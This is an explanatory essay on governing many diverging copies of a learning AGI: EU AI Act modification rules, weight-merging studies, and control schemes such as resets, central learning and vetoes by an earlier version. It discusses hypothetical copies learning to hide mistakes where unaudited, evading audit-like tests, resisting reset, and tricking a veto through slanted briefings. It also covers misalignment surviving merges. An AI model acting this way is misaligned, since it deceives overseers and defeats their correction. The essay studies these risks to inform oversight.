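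Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. According to Recital 128, the modified system counts as a new AI system. Article 43 therefore requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with its current user.

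Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the original assessment and described it in the technical documentation. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr adds that what the system learns must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Like the FDA's plans, this rule allows a limited process of change.

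Suppose all 1,000 copies screen job applicants. The provider has documented that learning might change a copy's error rates, but that the rates for men and women will stay within two percentage points of each other. A year later the average gap is one point, but one copy has a gap of five. The Act doesn't say whether "system" means that copy or the whole group. Article 43 covers a modified system that stays with its current user, so the more natural reading is that only this copy needs a new assessment.

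*Article 15* deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect what it learns from later. For example, a copy that prefers graduates of one university when hiring will mostly see how those graduates perform, and may never find out that it was wrong about the others. Providers must design learning systems to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must take measures against any loops that remain. But almost everything an AGI did would create some feedback loop, and the provider would have to work out which ones were dangerous.

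In the original assessment, providers can choose how broadly to describe future changes. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because it affects who pays for later reassessment. An AGI's provider would be tempted to write that each copy may learn whatever its job requires, which would rule out almost nothing. Schnurr suggests that regulators publish criteria, numerical thresholds where feasible, and examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

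Medical devices must also comply with an older EU law that has no exception for learning. *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that manufacturers must report any change that may affect safety or performance to a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products. The older law also requires software to be repeatable. If that means giving the same output under the same conditions, no device that keeps learning could comply.

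Two EU advisory groups recommend applying the AI Act's exception to medical devices too, but their guidance isn't binding. Hogan Lovells doubts that every notified body will follow it, because a body that allowed a change without assessing it might later face legal claims.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

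| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after release |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements begin for listed purposes, such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

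The postponed requirements include those on feedback loops in Article 15. Article 43, on conformity assessment, has not been postponed, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply.

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the requirements begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Much like an aircraft type certificate, the exemption extends to later units of the same "type and model" if one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline and the design stays the same.

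A developer could therefore put one copy to work screening applicants in November 2027 and start the other 999 a year later under the same exemption. The 2026 regulation doesn't settle whether a copy's "design" includes its weights. If it does, a copy could lose its exemption by learning, but if "design" means only the learning algorithm and reward function, a copy could change enormously and remain exempt.

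The AI Act recognises continual learning as a specialism. Notified bodies will have to state which kinds of AI they are competent to assess, and one category is systems that learn from their environment. Another covers agents and other emerging technologies, which is probably where a brain-like AGI would belong. The Act's requirements affect aircraft only indirectly, because the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules.

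### When nobody can list the changes

All three models depend on a description of what the product is supposed to be or how it may change. Schnurr points out that general-purpose AI systems usually have no initial conformity assessment and so no defined purpose to compare later changes with. A copy that handles paperwork in a shipping office probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the rules on substantial modification wouldn't apply however much it changed. The developer would still have the Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models.

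If the shipping company started using the copy to rank staff for promotion, the copy would become a high-risk system and would need an assessment. But suppose nobody asks for a ranking, and the copy starts recording which workers are slow and giving them worse shifts. Schnurr thinks the Act's rule about changes of purpose is poorly suited to such cases, because it assumes that someone decides to use the system in a new way.

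Change plans would also be hard to write for an AGI. The stroke software's plan works because the software has one task and the manufacturer can describe a successful update. Companies would want an AGI that keeps learning partly because they can't predict what its job will require. A provider could list limits instead of changes, for example that a copy may learn anything as long as it still refuses to falsify records. That seems the most promising way to adapt change plans, but a regulator would then have to test whether each copy was within its limits, which is hard while the copies keep learning.

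Even if every copy stayed within its limits, the group might not be safe. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient. The first system's provider follows an approved plan to update it on newer patient data, and its estimates improve. But the alarm system was tested with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

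The same could happen among copies that pass work to one another. A thousand copies can form 499,500 pairs, and any pair could stop working well together when either copy learns something new.

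## Can the copies' weights be merged back into one?

The owner of 1,000 diverging copies might try to merge them back into one system that had learned from all 1,000 jobs. Evaluators would then have one system to test, and any new copy of it would start out knowing what all 1,000 had learned.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects merging what copies learn to be one of AI's great advantages over people. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that AI systems will eventually learn on the job as people do and combine what all their copies have learned, so that one AI in effect learns every job in the world. He thought such an AI might become superintelligent quite quickly even if nobody improved its algorithms. His essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a company whose central AI keeps sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learn, though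 he was only 25% sure that the picture was roughly right.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also expects each extra copy to add less. He suggests that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot at work and the next 1,000 somewhat less. He doubts that the millionth would find anything important that all the others had missed.

Patel doesn't commit to a method. The central AI might read its copies' summaries or train on what they bring back, as the researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him. Existing products offer little guidance. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel points out that the ones that learn from use, such as Cursor's autocomplete model, have learned the same thing from all their users. The most literal way to combine copies that have learned different things is to merge their weights, which researchers have studied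 extensively in today's AI systems.

### What averaging keeps

The simplest merge is an average. Let θ₀ be the weights in the saved state and θᵢ the current weights of copy *i*, so that learning has changed that copy's weights by τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. The merged weights are then

θ₀ + *c* × (average of the τᵢ)

where *c* is a scaling factor, often 1.

Averaging the copies' weights preserves the changes they all share and shrinks those that only a few of them made. If all 1,000 copies learn a new tax rule and store it in the same way, the merged system gets that change at full strength, but if only one copy learns a hospital's filing system, that change shrinks to a thousandth of its strength. The owner could add the changes instead of averaging them, but adding 1,000 full-sized changes might push the weights far beyond anything that any copy had tried.

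Averaging can work very well when the models have learned similar things. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced "model soups", made by averaging the weights of several versions of one model, each fine-tuned for the same task with different settings. A soup of image classifiers got 90.94% right on the ImageNet test, a record at the time, and took no more computation to run than a single classifier.

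Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed soon afterwards that developers could add and subtract what they called task vectors, the changes that training on a task makes to a model's weights. Adding two task vectors to a model gave it some of both skills. They also trained GPT-2 on toxic text and subtracted the resulting change from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

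### Why a common start matters

A network's error is like the height of a landscape in which each location is a possible set of weights. Two well-trained networks are at low points, and averaging their weights gives the point halfway between them. That point is also low if both networks are in the same valley, but if a ridge separates them, the averaged network can be terrible even though both originals are good.

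Jonathan Frankle and colleagues tested when this happens in 2020, with an experiment much like copying an AGI. They trained a network for a while, duplicated it, and trained the two copies on the same images in different random orders. Then they measured the error along the straight line between the copies' final weights. When they duplicated networks at the start of training, the error rose partway along the line for all but the simplest one. When they waited until about 3% of the way through training for one small classifier, or about 20% for a larger one, the error no longer rose.

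That is encouraging for merging copies of an experienced AGI, which would separate after a long period of learning. But Frankle's copies were still trained on the same images after they separated, whereas the AGI's copies would have different jobs.

Networks that didn't start from the same weights often have a ridge between them because they use different units for the same purpose. For example, a network might have two units, one that detects overdue invoices and one that detects missing signatures. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total is above 0.75. An input is 1 if the problem is present and 0 if it isn't. Each pair of numbers in the table gives a unit's weights for overdue invoices and missing signatures, in that order.

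| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | What happens if an invoice is overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Unit 1 fires |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Unit 2 fires |
| Average of A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Neither fires, because 0.5 is below 0.75 |

Copies A and B do the same job perfectly, but their two units have swapped roles. A network built by averaging their weights doesn't respond to an overdue invoice alone or a missing signature alone. When both problems occur together, both units fire.

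Real networks can mismatch in far more ways, since the units in a layer of 512 can be arranged in more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ orders without changing what the network does. In 2022 Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues presented ways to reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging their weights. This let them merge two image classifiers trained separately from scratch with almost no increase in error, as long as the networks were very wide.

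### Merging before the copies move far apart

If copies become harder to merge as their weights move apart, their owner could merge them often. Federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2016, does this with devices such as phones. A server sends every phone the same weights, each phone trains them on its own data for a while and sends back the new weights, and the server averages these and starts again. McMahan's group also averaged the weights of two digit recognisers that had each learned from 600 examples. The average performed better than either recogniser when both had started from the same random weights, but much worse when they had started from different ones.

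Federated averaging has trouble when the data differ from phone to phone. Suppose one weight *w* affects two copies, and that copy A's error is 9*w*² while copy B's is (*w* − 1)². If they learn separately, A settles at 0 and B at 1. Their average is 0.5, which gives a total error of 2.5. The best shared setting is 0.1, with a total error of 0.9, because A's error rises much faster than B's as *w* moves away from its best value. Averaging the copies' weights after every small step would lead to 0.1, but averaging them only after each copy has finished learning would give 0.5.

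Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues called this problem client drift in 2020, although the devices spread apart more than they drift in a common direction. Their remedy makes each device correct for the difference between its own direction of learning and that of the other devices. Without such a correction, accuracy fell by up to 55% in a 2018 experiment by Yue Zhao and colleagues when each device had examples of only one category.

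Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues described in 2023, allows longer gaps between merges. Eight groups of processors each trained a copy of a language model for 500 steps and then shared only the total change in its weights. The resulting model performed as well as one trained with constant communication, though the groups communicated about 500 times less. In 2024, Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers across three continents.

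DiLoCo is the closest to what Patel describes, but its copies all learn to predict text, and they never train separately for long. Merging the AGI's copies every few minutes would prevent them from specialising. An owner who wanted 1,000 specialists would have to let the copies learn separately for longer, and would want to know how long they could do so and still be merged.

### How far apart is too far?

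*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 merges of language models that had specialised in subjects such as mathematics, coding and medicine. Seven merges failed badly, producing a model that scored more than ten points below the original or could hardly predict text at all. The other 15 stayed within a point of the original or improved on it.

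To predict the failures, they calculated a score from the weights before merging:

score = *c*√(*I*/*K*)

Here *K* is the number of specialists and *I* is the variance of their changes, averaged over the weights. *I* therefore measures how much the specialists' weights differ, not how much their behaviour does. All five merges that scored above 0.0019 failed, but so did two that scored below it. A high score is therefore a strong warning that a merge will fail, but a low score doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. After fixing the threshold, the researchers predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before testing them, and 12 predictions were correct.

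One of their experiments closely resembles the case of copies with different jobs. They trained one copy of a small model on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts, and calculated the score as the copies learned. It grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens each copy had read. After a billion tokens each, averaging was still harmless, and the fitted curve would cross the threshold at about 7.5 billion. When the researchers raised the learning rate fivefold, the copies reached the range where averaging does harm within another billion tokens. Each copy had become better at its own subject, but the model made by averaging them scored 35.8, compared with 56.1 for the original.

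If a brain-like AGI followed the same square-root law, copies that worked apart for four times as long would have only twice the score. But copies that learned faster, whose lessons the owner would most want, would have less time before merging became dangerous.

Several methods are designed to resolve conflicts between the specialists' changes. TIES discards small changes, determines whether the rest would raise or lower each weight overall, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE discards changes at random and enlarges the rest. PRISM, which Lee and colleagues propose, averages first and then shrinks the result, more strongly in layers where the specialists' changes conflict. The table shows average scores on six tests.

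| Specialists merged | Original model | Plain average | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | 68.0 | 49.5 | 67.8 |
| Japanese and biomedicine | 56.1 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| Mathematics and finance | 68.1 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| A reasoning model and a general assistant | 59.3 | 62.6 | 59.6 |
| Eight specialists with little spread | 68.1 | 68.0 | 68.0 |

PRISM prevents two of the three collapses, mostly by restoring the model's starting weights. When merging mathematics and coding, it retained the changes to only about 0.1% of the weights. The merged model solved 30.2% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist, and 51.2% of a set of coding problems, compared with 59.8% for the coding specialist. These scores are much better than a collapse, but the merge did not produce one AI that had learned both jobs.

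### How many copies can one merge absorb?

The largest study of numbers is more favourable. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They drew on specialists in nine subjects, including algebra, biology and code, and measured how badly each merged model predicted unseen text. The average error followed a simple formula:

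error = *L* + *A*/(*k* + *b*)

*L* is the lowest error that merging can reach, *k* is the number of specialists, and *A* and *b* are constants. *L* was lower for bigger models. Most of the gain came from the first five or six specialists. If *b* is zero, merging five specialists gives 80% of the improvement over a single specialist that merging an unlimited number would give, and merging ten gives 90%. This fits Patel's guess about diminishing returns, though they set in much earlier than his thousandth consultant.

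*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each specialist's own skill survived merging and found much worse results. Merging eight models typically reduced their performance by 10–25%. In about two thirds of 25 randomly chosen groups of eight, performance on the worst-affected task fell by more than 30%. Only one of the 25 groups kept every task within 10% of its original level.

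Merging reduced accuracy on some tasks much more than on others. After one merge, a model's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%. Its accuracy at recognising whether two questions meant the same thing fell from 88.0% to 63.2%, about what it would get by always answering "no".

Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. A merged model can improve on average across nine subjects while losing most of one specialist model's knowledge. An owner with a copy in a hospital would care more about losing that copy's skill than about a small improvement everywhere else.

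Cao and colleagues also found that the choice of tasks mattered much more than the method. Conflicts between the weights barely predicted a collapse, but differences between the models' internal activity did. The weight measures they tried were all ratios or angles, which leave out how far the models' weights had moved, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues, who also found that disagreement over whether a weight should go up or down was a poor predictor.

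Even a perfect average might lack abilities that come from learning several tasks together. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested whether models that answer questions about another model's internal activity could discover a secret word that the other model was hiding. None of them had been trained to do this. A model trained on two related tasks found the word 23.7% of the time. Models trained on only one of the tasks found it at most 9.5% of the time, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%. About two thirds of the change from joint training was in directions that no weighted average of the separate models could reach.

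*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends testing merged models on problems that require several skills at once. If the AGI resembled these models, merging 1,000 copies might combine parts of their knowledge without producing the insights that a single worker would gain by doing several of the jobs.

### What happens to values in a merge?

Copies A and B had come to value hiding a mistake at about +0.53 and −0.53 because A worked without audits and B worked with them. Averaging those values gives zero, a disposition that neither copy has and that nobody has tested in a system with their combined experience. The original also started at zero, but it didn't know what A had learned about which mistakes go unnoticed or what B had learned about how auditors work. If a copy hides a mistake whenever its estimate is zero or higher, the merged system would lose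 B's caution and hide a mistake at the first opportunity.

The result also depends on how many of the copies come from each office. If three quarters came from A's office, the average would be about +0.26. If the owner then sent the merged system to every office, B's employer would get a worker that leaned towards hiding mistakes.

Real dispositions involve many weights and may not average so neatly. The best evidence again comes from Zhou and Rodolà, who merged models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. They stored the changes from training in adapters, small sets of weights added to an original model that stays fixed. The table shows how much of one model's broad misalignment survived when they mixed its adapter with another.

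| Share of the second adapter in the mix | Second model also misaligned | Second model harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% |
| 25% | 84% | 51% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% |

One misaligned model had learned from bad medical advice and the other from risky financial advice. Merging the two barely reduced the fault they shared, but an equal mix with a harmless model almost eliminated it. By analogy, merging 1,000 copies could remove a fault found in only one of them but would do little about a fault that the same flawed reward function had given them all.

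However, merging can reduce a model's broad misalignment faster than it reduces a specific harmful behavior. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the mix, the model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. An evaluator who asked only general questions might conclude that merging had fixed the model. The gap was statistically clear in 22 of 28 comparisons, and none clearly showed the reverse.

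Other studies also find that merging with a safer model helps. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports that merging medical and financial specialist models with a related safety-trained model made them much safer with little or no loss of skill. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025), merging a fine-tuned model with its version from before fine-tuning reduced the harm that fine-tuning had done to its safety. An owner could likewise merge each copy with the original's saved state, though in the example that would only halve A's leaning, to about +0.27.

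Merging could also weaken the AGI's restraint while leaving its dangerous knowledge intact. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending safety-trained models with the raw models they came from. As the raw model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language worsened until they were about as bad as the raw model's, but knowledge relevant to making weapons hardly changed.

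Some copies may also influence the merged system more than others. Zhou and Rodolà normally scaled the two adapters to the same size. When they left one strongly aligned adapter at its natural size, a 10% share was enough to remove both kinds of misalignment. A small share of a dangerous copy might likewise make the merged system dangerous if that copy had changed the most, though they didn't test that. Evaluations of the separate copies wouldn't carry over to the merged system, so the owner would need to test it as a new product.

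### Concepts that only one copy has

All these experiments used models with a fixed number of units and fixed connections between them. A brain-like AGI might keep inventing concepts and changing its wiring as it worked, which would make its copies harder to merge.

The copies would begin with the same concepts in the same places because of their shared upbringing. But the hospital copy might use some spare units for a ward's unwritten rules, while the shipping copy used the same units for customs delays. After averaging, those units would respond weakly to both. Ainsworth's approach of matching units could help if both copies had invented the same concept in different places, but it couldn't find a match for a concept that only one copy had.

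The copies' values could get mixed up in the same way. On Byrnes's account, an agent comes to like or dislike particular concepts. Suppose A has come to like working without a log, and B represents night shifts with the same units A uses for working without a log. The merged system might acquire a mild liking for night shifts that neither copy had. Nobody has observed this effect, and the argument for it rests on how such a system would probably store its values.

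The merged system could keep every copy's new units side by side instead of averaging them. But if each of the 1,000 copies had added 1% to the original's size, the merged system would be 11 times as large as the original. Someone would also have to connect the new units to one another, because the hospital copy never learned how its ward's rules relate to customs delays.

Merging is also harder if the copies' wiring changes. Brains form and lose synapses throughout life, and copies of an AGI that did the same would soon have different connections. To average a connection that only one copy has, the owner would have to treat it as zero in all the others. Averaging two copies would halve its strength, and averaging 1,000 would almost erase it.

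Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that some machines couldn't share weights. In a digital computer, the same weights do the same thing on any suitable machine, so thousands of copies can learn from different data and pool the changes. Analogue hardware could use far less power by computing with the physical quirks of its own circuits, but the weights it learned would work only in that device. Hinton called this "mortal computation" in 2022, because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

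People are in the same position and have to teach each other with words. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits of information. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains as many bits as 160 billion such sentences. He thinks this difference could let digital systems learn far more than any person.

Hinton's argument counts both for and against Patel's prediction. It explains why pooling could be so powerful, but it mainly describes copies that keep exchanging weight changes while their weights still correspond, as in DiLoCo. Developers could read every weight in two digital copies and still not know which of their concepts match. And if they built a brain-like AGI on analogue chips to save power, they couldn't make exact copies of it. They would have to train each AGI separately or have one teach another.

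An alternative to averaging minds is to connect them. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagine artificial connections between two or more human brains. The connections might only improve communication, or might eventually join the brains into a single mind, like split-brain surgery in reverse. Sotala and Valpola suggest that the brains could gradually learn to understand each other's signals, because the cortex can learn to use signals from new sources.

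Sotala and Valpola's proposal is a thought experiment, but it suits a brain-like AGI better than averaging does, because the copies wouldn't need matching units or wiring. But the owner would have to keep every connected copy running, so joining all 1,000 wouldn't reduce the computing needed. Joining A and B would also keep both of their attitudes to hiding mistakes, and the owner couldn't tell in advance which one would determine the joined mind's behavior.

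## Can copies be kept in step without merging weights?

An owner who doesn't want to average the copies' weights could restart them regularly from a saved state, or send all their experience to one central learner and copy that. The copies could also teach one another in words, or an earlier version of the AGI could check the later versions' decisions. Nobody has tried any of this with a brain-like AGI. Central learning has worked well in fleets of robots, but the case for regular restarts rests on argument.

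### Resetting the copies

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Carl Shulman, 2010) proposed resets for emulations, which are hypothetical programs that reproduce particular human brains. An organisation would save the state of an emulation it trusted and test copies of it with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. It would then start as many copies as it needed, delete each after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state, so that no copy ran long enough for its values to drift.

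Shulman assumes that these copies would accept deletion for the sake of their shared aims. Some copies might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out. An AGI copy that still wanted what the original wanted would also lose little if the original replaced it. But the copies the owner most needs to reset are those whose values have changed, and they would have a reason to resist.

Resets also destroy what the copies learn at work. Suppose a copy learns its job at a steady rate over 26 weeks, and copy A hides one mistake a week in its lightly checked office. The table shows the effect of different intervals between resets.

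| Weeks between resets | Average share of job training a copy has | A's estimate of hiding mistakes just before a reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | +0.06 |
| 4 | 8% | +0.21 |
| 13 | 25% | +0.45 |
| 26 | 50% | +0.56 |
| 52 | 75% | +0.60 |

Weekly resets keep A close to the original, but they mean its employer always has a beginner. With resets every 26 weeks, copies have half their training on average, but A's values move almost as far as they ever will. These invented figures are unfavourable to resets because they assume that A's values change faster than its skills. If values took ten years to shift, the owner could reset the copies every two years, and they would have 88% of their training on average. Nobody knows which case a brain-like AGI would resemble.

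For longer jobs, Shulman suggests training a copy first, saving its new state and using that for later resets. A hospital copy could then start every week with six months of hospital experience. It would also carry over any changes those six months had made to its values, so the owner would have to test the new state. A thousand different jobs could each require a separately tested state, which would go out of date as the workplace changed.

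Short terms do reduce the amount of simulated experience that testing requires. Simulating 300 six-month terms takes 150 years of experience, while 300 one-week terms take less than six. However, 1,000 copies with weekly resets would go through 52,000 terms a year, so a failure that occurred in one term in 1,000 would still happen about once a week.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of emulations. All the copies of one person form a "clan", whose members trust one another more than families or identical twins do today. Most work is done by "spurs", copies that are made in the morning and end or retire by the close of the working day. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three but gives up the chance to learn from their tasks. Longer-lived copies do the learning, and employers then make many copies of a trained worker.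 He expects even these minds to grow inflexible with experience and lose out to younger ones within a few centuries of subjective time.

In Hanson's economy, workers vary little even though trainees vary a lot. An owner of AGIs could likewise let 1,000 copies learn separately, pick the best and replace the others with copies of it. That would remove the differences between the copies but discard what the other 999 had learned. It could also spread a bad habit. An owner who judged copies by their supervisors' satisfaction might pick A because it hid its mistakes well.

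Hanson thinks Shulman underestimates the drawbacks of keeping minds alike. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that relying on brief copies of one central mind could greatly reduce innovation. A mind that is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each task than a specialist, and there may be no easy way to combine the specialists. He also doubts that anyone could easily find and remove differences in values, because values may not be separable from the rest of a large mind.

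Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask how an institution could keep its AGIs' values stable for millions of years. They accept that constant resets would make AGIs incompetent, so they propose frequent resets only for tasks that need little background. On longer tasks, less experienced AGIs would supervise the more experienced ones and keep retesting them. Several AGIs with slightly different backgrounds could also vote on a decision. If each of three AGIs had an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time, but voting wouldn't correct a fault they all shared.

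Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. But they assume that the institution already knows how to give an AGI the intended goals, can afford expensive precautions and has no serious rivals. A company renting out 1,000 copies might have none of these advantages. Finnveden and colleagues also note that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AGIs might matter morally too.

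Shulman warned that a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of a loyal saved state, perhaps with one copy to watch each resident. These copies could protect a liberal democracy or enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but they could also keep a totalitarian regime in power permanently. Today's dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may one day refuse an order, but resetting the copies to their loyal state would remove that check.

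Hanson doubts that groups with identical values would grow to cover the world, because contracts and property rights already provide many of the benefits of cooperation more cheaply. This is a reason to doubt that such groups would win in a free market, but it is less reassuring if a government deliberately builds one regardless of cost.

### One learner for everyone's experience

With central learning, the copies send back records of what they did and how it turned out. One system trains on all the records, and the owner then replaces every copy with the new version.

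*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that kept up to 96 robots in step by training one shared control program on their pooled experience. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure. After a failure, the system took the last few seconds before things went wrong and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the shared program to imitate what had worked in those moments. When the task was packaging phones, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no data. Larger fleets generally did better when each robot spent the same time collecting data.

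*Learning while Deploying* (2026) is closer to the case of copies with different jobs. In that project, 16 two-armed robots helped train a single program for eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and its average success rate reached 95%. These are strong results for central learning, but they concern physical skills, and neither project measured anything like honesty.

In the comments under the transcript of an early 2026 interview with Byrnes, readers debated whether central learning could produce new knowledge. One pointed out that humanity's knowledge has grown over thousands of years because each generation teaches the next. Similarly, a million instances of one Claude model could each gather a week of experience, and the developer could use that experience to train the next model a month later.

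Byrnes replied that it made no difference whether the developer trained a successor or the same model on this material, and he doubted that either would work for long. A model doesn't get smarter by training on everything it writes. It could instead think for a while, write up its conclusions and train only on those, which he thought might help a little. But some conclusions would be wrong, and training would make them persistent and the model confident in them. It would then make further mistakes because of them and eventually get "dumber and dumber".

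Another reader objected to part of this, pointing out that in the ideal case, training a model on a very large sample of its own output changes nothing, because the model already predicts that output as well as possible. Byrnes agreed, but only for ordinary random samples. If the developer samples at a low "temperature", a setting that favours the model's most likely answers, repeated training makes the model's predictions more and more certain.

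Suppose a model gives answer X 60% of the time and answer Y 40% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, so X now appears 69% of the time. If the model learns to match those samples and the developer repeats the process, X's share rises to 84%, then 96%, then 99.8%. After four rounds, the model is almost certain of X without any new evidence.

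Another reply was that models deteriorate when developers train them on output that nobody has checked against the real world. Agents with real jobs could run experiments and consult people, and the developer could train the next model on the finished results. Training on their raw reasoning would be like giving a schoolchild the lab notebooks of a million graduate students instead of a textbook.

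The robot results support this reply for work where success is easy to recognise. They don't show that an LLM could invent whole fields without outside feedback, as mathematicians have, which is Byrnes's main reason for doubt. His objection was also about LLMs. He expects that a brain-like AGI could build on its own thinking, so a central learner of that kind might avoid the problem.

But checking the results wouldn't necessarily protect the AGI's values. Most of A's hidden mistakes would be recorded as successes, because the supervisor was satisfied afterwards. Averaging A's and B's weights might cancel out their opposite leanings, but a central learner with records from both offices could learn that hiding mistakes works only where nobody audits. The owner would then send that lesson to all 1,000 workplaces, and a test that resembled an audit wouldn't reveal it.

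Central learning may not need records from every copy. Patel expects each extra copy to add less, and suggests that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies. For example, every tenfold increase in copies might halve the remaining errors. Learning from 1,000 copies would then eliminate 87.5% of the errors left after learning from one, and learning from a million would raise that only to about 98%.

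A reader of Patel's essay replied that some jobs, such as AI research, have so many rare but important problems that even the billionth copy would find something new. If each copy has a probability *p* of meeting a problem in a year, the chance that at least one of *N* copies meets it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For a problem that one copy in a million meets in a year, that chance is 0.1% with 1,000 copies and 63% with a million. The value of the extra copies therefore depends on how much such problems matter. The fleet of 96 in the robot experiments is far too small to test this.

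Patel also thinks people underrate how much of a job depends on skills specific to one company. A copy in a new workplace will always have such skills to learn, though few will be useful elsewhere. An owner of 100,000 copies could let 1,000 learn for the group and regularly reset the rest to the latest central version. Far fewer copies would then need individual retesting, but 99,000 customers would have workers that never built up knowledge of their workplaces.

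### Teaching in words

The copies could also keep their own weights and share what they learn as people do, through conversation, manuals and notes. Each copy would keep its job skills, and a supervisor could read what they shared. But some skills are hard to put into words. A hospital copy might become good at noticing that a patient is about to get worse without being able to explain how it knows.

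The volume of notes would also be a problem. If each of the 1,000 copies wrote 10,000 tokens of notes a day, together they would produce 10 million tokens, or roughly 7.5 million words. A copy reading at an ordinary human speed would need about 500 hours to read one day's notes. The copies would have to read summaries or look up only what they needed. Since they would look up different things, their knowledge would keep diverging.

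Shared notes can also change how the copies behave. Zhao and colleagues found that notes from harmless tasks were enough to make the agents they tested less safe, so a manual that many copies use could make them all drift in the same way.

If the owner reset each copy every week, the copy could leave its replacement a handover note, so the hospital copy wouldn't have to ask again where the forms were. But A might write that the supervisor is happier when nobody logs small errors, and its replacement would start with that lesson. A supervisor might spot that sentence and delete it. Reading the notes wouldn't catch everything, though, because training data can pass on traits that no reader would notice.

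### A veto for an earlier version

Byrnes suggests letting an earlier saved version veto a later one's decisions, which would allow the copies to keep learning. Suppose that each of the 1,000 copies makes one important decision a day and the original spends ten minutes reviewing each decision. That is about 167 hours of work a day, which seven instances of the original could do by running around the clock. The reviews would therefore take little computing compared with running the copies.

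The original knows nothing about what has happened since it was saved. If the hospital copy wants to change a patient's dose because of a new guideline, someone has to tell the original about the guideline. If the hospital copy wrote that briefing itself, it could easily trick the original, which is what Byrnes worries about.

Finnveden and colleagues propose some protection against this. The institution would start several fresh copies of the original and give them different summaries of the case, with the evidence and arguments in different orders. The copies would then compare their conclusions. Conclusions that depended on the order of the arguments would be a warning sign. Other AI systems could also argue against the hospital copy's plan by searching for an accurate summary that would make the original reject it.

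The veto works best if the judges are about as capable as the AGI they are judging. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could ensure this by never improving its AI. But a brain-like AGI would become more capable as it learned. After several years, a copy might understand things that the original couldn't follow even with a fair briefing, so the veto would be weakest against the copies that had changed most.

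Byrnes also worries about holding back a version that has improved, and he jokes that his own younger self was "a naïve baby". A copy that had learned to recognise a subtle kind of fraud might want to stop a payment that looked fine to the original. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods for preventing drift would prevent changes that come from learning and reflection, which many people would want.

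An owner could limit this drawback by using the veto only for decisions that are hard to reverse, and by sending disagreements to a person instead of always letting the original win. But a copy could still do harm through many small decisions that nobody thought worth checking. For example, A would never ask for permission to hide a mistake.

The owner could also combine methods, for example by resetting copies that do short tasks and using the veto for the rest. The table compares the effects of each method on its own.

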